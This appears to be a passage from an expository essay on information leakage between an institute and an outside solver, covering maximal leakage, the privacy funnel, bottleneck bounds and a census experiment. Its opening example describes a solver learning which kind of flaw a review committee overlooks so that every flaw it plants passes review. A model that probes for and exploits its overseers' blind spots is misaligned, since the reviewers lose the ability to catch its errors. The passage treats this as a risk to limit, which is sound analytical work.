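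The institute's agenda contains 10 bits, and a fact about its review committee might contain just as many. Suppose a schedule can have any of 1,024 kinds of flaw, and the committee overlooks one of them. A solver that introduces a flaw at random gets it past the committee one time in 1,024. If it learns which kind the committee overlooks, it can succeed every time. Learning the agenda doesn't by itself get any flaw past the committee. The agenda may also be out of date in a year, while the committee may keep overlooking the same kind of flaw on every project.

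Issa and colleagues showed that ten bits of maximal leakage can multiply an observer's expected gain by at most 1,024, whatever the observer values. In the example of the overlooked flaw, an increase that large is enough to turn a remote chance into a certainty. A limit in bits therefore has to be much stricter when the worst outcome is severe.

Alvim and colleagues propose giving each part of a secret a *worth*, which might reflect the harm from disclosing it. A combination can be worth more than the sum of its parts. For example, an encrypted message and its key are each nearly worthless alone, but together they reveal the message. Worth should also account for correlations, so if a person's postcode, date of birth and gender identify them 60% of the time, those details together should be worth at least 60% as much as the person's identity. The institute could similarly treat the break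 rule as sensitive because of what it implies about fatigue. The small message criterion covers a leak's length, speed and accuracy, and worth would add a measure of how much the leak matters. But the institute would have to estimate that worth, and it may not know its own blind spots.

### The privacy funnel

The trade-off between usefulness and ignorance has a formal version, which Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, called the *privacy funnel*. Let *S* be the secret, *D* the full data of a problem, and *T* the version the institute sends. The institute chooses how to turn *D* into *T* so as to

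minimise *I*(*S*;*T*), subject to *I*(*D*;*T*) ≥ *r*.

In other words, *T* must contain at least *r* bits about the problem and as few as possible about the secret.

Suppose the secret is the exact weight the institute puts on split shifts, which has 1,024 equally likely values. The problem contains 10 bits about this weight and 10 unrelated bits about the bus trips.

| Bits sent about the problem | Least they can reveal about the weight | Most they can reveal |
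|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 15 | 5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 |

A careful institute sends the trips before the weight, so at 10 bits it has revealed nothing about the weight. A careless institute that sends the weight first has revealed all of it by then, even though the two versions are equally informative about the problem.

The middle column follows from the chain rule. Because *T* depends on the secret only through the problem data,

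*I*(*D*;*T*) = *I*(*S*;*T*) + *I*(*D*;*T*|*S*) ≤ *I*(*S*;*T*) + *H*(*D*|*S*).

The leakage is therefore at least *r* − *H*(*D*|*S*), where *H*(*D*|*S*) is the information in the problem that is unrelated to the secret, here 10 bits. *Bottleneck Problems* (Asoodeh and Calmon, 2020) gives this bound and shows when the institute can send some information about the problem without leaking any about the secret. This is always possible if the problem data have more possible values than the secret, but never if the data have only two possible values and depend on the secret. That is why, in the earlier example with two agendas, anything the solver learns about whether a problem concerns scheduling also reveals something about the agenda.

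The best way to alter the data is usually hard to find, so Makhdoumi and colleagues use a method that finds a good one, though not necessarily the best. They start by sending all the data and then repeatedly merge two values, so that the observer can no longer tell them apart. At each step they merge the pair that most reduces the leakage while keeping at least *r* bits about the data. They tested this on US census records, releasing altered data on age, gender and education while trying to hide age and income.

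They also showed that leakage limits harm. If an observer's loss from a wrong belief always lies between −*L* and *L*, then *I* bits of leakage can reduce the average loss by at most about 2.35*L*√*I*. One problem in the two-agenda example leaks 0.029 bits, so the limit is 0.40 when *L* is 1, but the solver's chance of a wrong guess actually falls by only 0.10. Because of the square root, halving the limit requires cutting the leakage to a quarter.

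The funnel treats every bit about the problem as equally useful, but a schedule computed without the right weight may be useless. *Deep Privacy Funnel Model* (2024) describes a related trade-off that also accounts for the complexity of the released data. A model for the institute should count only the information that affects the answer. For example, if the best schedule changes only when the weight passes 256, 512 or 768, the institute can get the same schedule by revealing only which quarter of the range the weight is in, which leaks 2 bits instead of 10.

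However, the institute may have to solve the problem to find out where the best schedule changes. The earlier catalogue of 32 evenly spaced weights avoids this and reveals nothing about the institute's own weight. But it works only because a single number describes the missing preference, and no catalogue can cover preferences that nobody can write down.
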